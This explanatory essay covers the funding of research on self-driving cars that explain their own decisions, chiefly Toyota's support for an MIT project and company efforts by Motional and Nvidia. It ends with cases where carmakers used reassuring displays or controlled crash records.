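In January 2016, Toyota opened the Toyota Research Institute, a company with an initial budget of $1 billion and Gill Pratt as its chief executive. By then, MIT and Stanford had started nearly 30 projects with Toyota's money. Pratt described only two of them to the press in *Gill Pratt Remarks* (2016), and one was "The Car Can Explain". He argued that people can't trust what they don't understand, and that someone must be able to audit any machine with the power to make decisions.

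Pratt also gave figures for the size of Toyota's fleet. The company sells about 10 million vehicles a year, and each lasts about ten years and travels about 10,000 miles a year, so together they cover

10 million × 10 × 10,000 = 1 trillion miles a year

He used this to argue that automated driving had to become far more reliable, but it also suggests why a carmaker would want the car itself to explain its actions. If software in every Toyota did something puzzling once in 100 million miles, the company would have 10,000 cases a year to investigate, and the NTSB took twenty months to investigate the Tempe crash.

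### The explanation project's share

The $25 million paid for the whole MIT centre, the Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center. Its *Projects* page lists 25 projects, some of which have little to do with cars, such as touch-sensitive skin for robots, a robot that can cross rough ground, and groups of people and computers that think together. Neither Toyota's announcements nor the explanation project's own page gives a figure for that project. An equal division would have given each project $1 million, but at least one of the others did not start until 2018.

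Toyota's staff followed the work as it progressed. According to MIT CSAIL's *Toyota Annual Review* (2017), Pratt spoke first at a day of presentations in September 2017, and Sussman gave one of the 17 fifteen-minute project talks, called "When Things Go Wrong". The programme listed his talk under verification and validation rather than driving, along with a project on proving that driving software is safe, so the organisers may have thought of his work more as a way for engineers to check a car than as something for its driver.

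By December 2019 the project had a 45-minute slot, and the Toyota-CSAIL Joint Research Center's *Quarterly Updates* (2019) named two people at the Toyota Research Institute as the project's liaisons. Gilpin thanked the institute and Sloan UCEM for funding in the acknowledgements of her 2020 thesis. Sloan UCEM, a programme of the charitable Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, supports doctoral students from groups underrepresented in science.

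The MIT group also presented its work to a cybersecurity research consortium set up by the defence company Northrop Grumman. In that presentation, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Kagal, Yuan and colleagues (2019) described explanation as one of four parts of a trustworthy machine, together with anomaly detection, data protection and records of where data came from. Their slides list several "technical champions" but do not show whether the consortium paid for any of the research.

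Although Toyota funded her project and had roughly 100 million vehicles on the road, Gilpin had no logs from real accidents and developed her method on a simulated Prius. Rus and her colleague Sertac Karaman planned to fit a Toyota with sensors, but for another of the centre's projects. Customers' privacy or pending lawsuits could have prevented Toyota from sharing crash data, so the lack of logs doesn't mean it refused to help.

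### Renewals, and the question of use

Toyota has renewed its university programme twice, and MIT has been part of it each time. The University of Michigan also joined during the first phase.

| Phase | Universities | Projects | Announced spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 3 | 98 | About $50 million for MIT and Stanford |
| 2021–2025 | 16 at the start | 35 joint projects at the start | More than $75 million |
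| 2026–2030 | 31 | 69 | No figure in the announcement |

When the Toyota Research Institute announced the second phase, it reported that the first had produced 69 patent applications and nearly 650 papers. It named three advances that had helped its own projects: reusing what a vision system has learned on one task for another, training robots on tasks that involve a lot of contact, and imitating how people drive around each other. MIT CSAIL's *MIT continues AI collaboration with Toyota Research Institute* repeated the list, which did not include the explanation project.

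University research sometimes reaches Toyota's engineers. The Toyota Research Institute (2023) described how a University of Michigan project on faster control software helped it solve a problem for Toyota's car business, in which a vehicle controller stopped responding when its targets changed suddenly. Neither that announcement nor Tsui's *Advancing Collaborative Research*, which announced the third phase, mentions the explanation project.

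These announcements contain no evidence that Toyota has used the MIT work in a vehicle. But they describe only a few of many projects, and a carmaker could use a log-reading program in its own workshops without telling anyone. Gilpin's later work may not have had Toyota's support. Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* describes testing vehicles with altered datasets as ongoing work at UC Santa Cruz, which is not on Toyota's list of universities for the second or third phase.

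Toyota now has considerable influence over which questions researchers study. According to the Toyota Research Institute's *Conducting Research with TRI*, one of the institute's researchers must help lead each joint project and keep it aligned with the institute's research vision. The institute's researcher, not the professor, registers and submits the proposal. A professor who wanted to study whether carmakers' explanations mislead courts would have to find someone at Toyota willing to propose it. The terms are looser for younger academics, who get two years of funding for riskier ideas but still need a Toyota partner to apply.

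Some of the people involved have worked for both Toyota and the universities it funded. Toyota (2016) announced that Rus and Li, who ran the two centres it was paying for, would sit on the Toyota Research Institute's advisory board. Two MIT professors, John Leonard and Russ Tedrake, joined the institute part time and kept their university posts. Toyota disclosed these roles at the time, and the people it named did not include Sussman or Kagal.

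These ties are not enough to show that Toyota shaped the explanation project's conclusions. Pratt wanted explanations partly so that people would trust cars, but Gilpin wrote, in a thesis that Pratt's institute helped fund, that simplifying an explanation to raise trust is unethical.

### Companies that explain their own software

Motional was much more directly involved in CW-Net, the planner that decides through named concepts. Seven of the paper's nine authors worked for Motional, including its chief executive, Laura Major, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The other two worked at MIT, and one of them, Julie Shah, had served on Gilpin's thesis committee.

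A university could hardly have done this research alone, because it required replacing a layer inside Motional's planner and driving the result in one of the company's test vehicles. In return, Motional gained a debugging tool. Tomov writes that the display helped the researchers understand and eventually fix the stops near the traffic cone. He also expects that such technology could become a requirement as regulators ask for more transparency, which would give Motional a head start.

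The paper reports the planner's failures, including its plan to drive into a cyclist, and Motional mentions that case in its publicity too. But Motional's publicity overstates how much the concepts explain, so the paper is a more reliable source on what the system can do. Anyone repeating the track tests would still need access to Motional's planner.

Companies have also released data that outside researchers depend on. Gilpin tested her monitors on the nuScenes recordings, which came from nuTonomy, a company that later became part of Motional.

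Wayve and Nvidia build explanations into their own driving models. Both sell driving technology to carmakers, so explanations are a product feature for them as well as a research topic. Because Nvidia released its Alpamayo models, other researchers could edit the models' words and discover that some of those words had little effect on the driving. A company that releases only a demonstration video avoids this kind of criticism.

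Nvidia's openness had limits, since licensing restrictions kept the team at Uber from testing Alpamayo-1.5 on images like those in its training data.

### Public money

Governments have paid for some of the work, often alongside companies. DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a network to caption another network's driving. They thanked both the DARPA programme and Berkeley DeepDrive, a university research centre with sponsors from the car industry.

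Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funded the project in which Winfield, Jirotka and others drafted a format for an ethical black box. The CEMA program, which explains a manoeuvre by simulating other drivers, came partly out of a publicly funded doctoral training centre in Edinburgh. The European Union's research programme has funded AITHENA, a project on explainable and accountable AI for automated vehicles that involves companies and research institutes.

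A public funder can support work that a carmaker has little reason to fund. An open recording format, for instance, mostly benefits investigators, insurers and injured people, and might make it easier to sue the manufacturer. But public grants seldom give researchers access to a fleet of cars. CEMA's tests ran only in simulation, and the draft black-box format was for social robots.

### Reassurance and control of the record

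Companies have openly used displays to calm passengers. *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (Heaven, 2020) describes a test ride that Upol Ehsan, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took in an Uber self-driving car. Anxious passengers could watch what the article calls a "pacifier" screen, which showed the road from the car's point of view, with hazards in orange and red and safe areas in blue.

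A screen like that shows what the software has registered, so it can reassure people when the software is wrong. In Tempe, such a display might have coloured the lane ahead as safe until 1.5 seconds before impact.

Toyota has also paid for research into public acceptance. It says its Collaborative Safety Research Center started a $35 million programme in January 2017, and that one of the four research tracks was partly meant "to support the social acceptance of advanced vehicle technologies". The centre still works with MIT, and Toyota (2025) announced that its 100th project, with the university's AgeLab, had studied what drivers do besides driving on highways, with and without driver assistance. That research could make cars safer by showing when drivers stop paying attention. But a company that measures success by acceptance has no reason to prefer a faithful explanation to a merely plausible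 one, even if it doesn't want to mislead people.

A company also decides which of its recordings to show. *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (Pratt, 2019) opens with a detailed reconstruction of a three-car crash on a California highway, in which nobody was hurt. The reconstruction was made from the cameras and sensors of a Lexus test vehicle that was there, and Toyota used the crash to promote Guardian. It shows how much a manufacturer can explain when it wants to, but it could not have shown Toyota's software to be at fault, because a person was driving the Lexus with its automation switched off.

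The incentives are very different when the software may be at fault. Cruise's staff did not tell officials that its taxi had dragged a woman along the road. In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The car sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers shortly afterwards, but the company told her family's lawyers that it could not find the data. The family had the record for the trial only because the car's own computer had survived and a specialist working for them was able to recover the data from it. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. In August 2025, a jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million.
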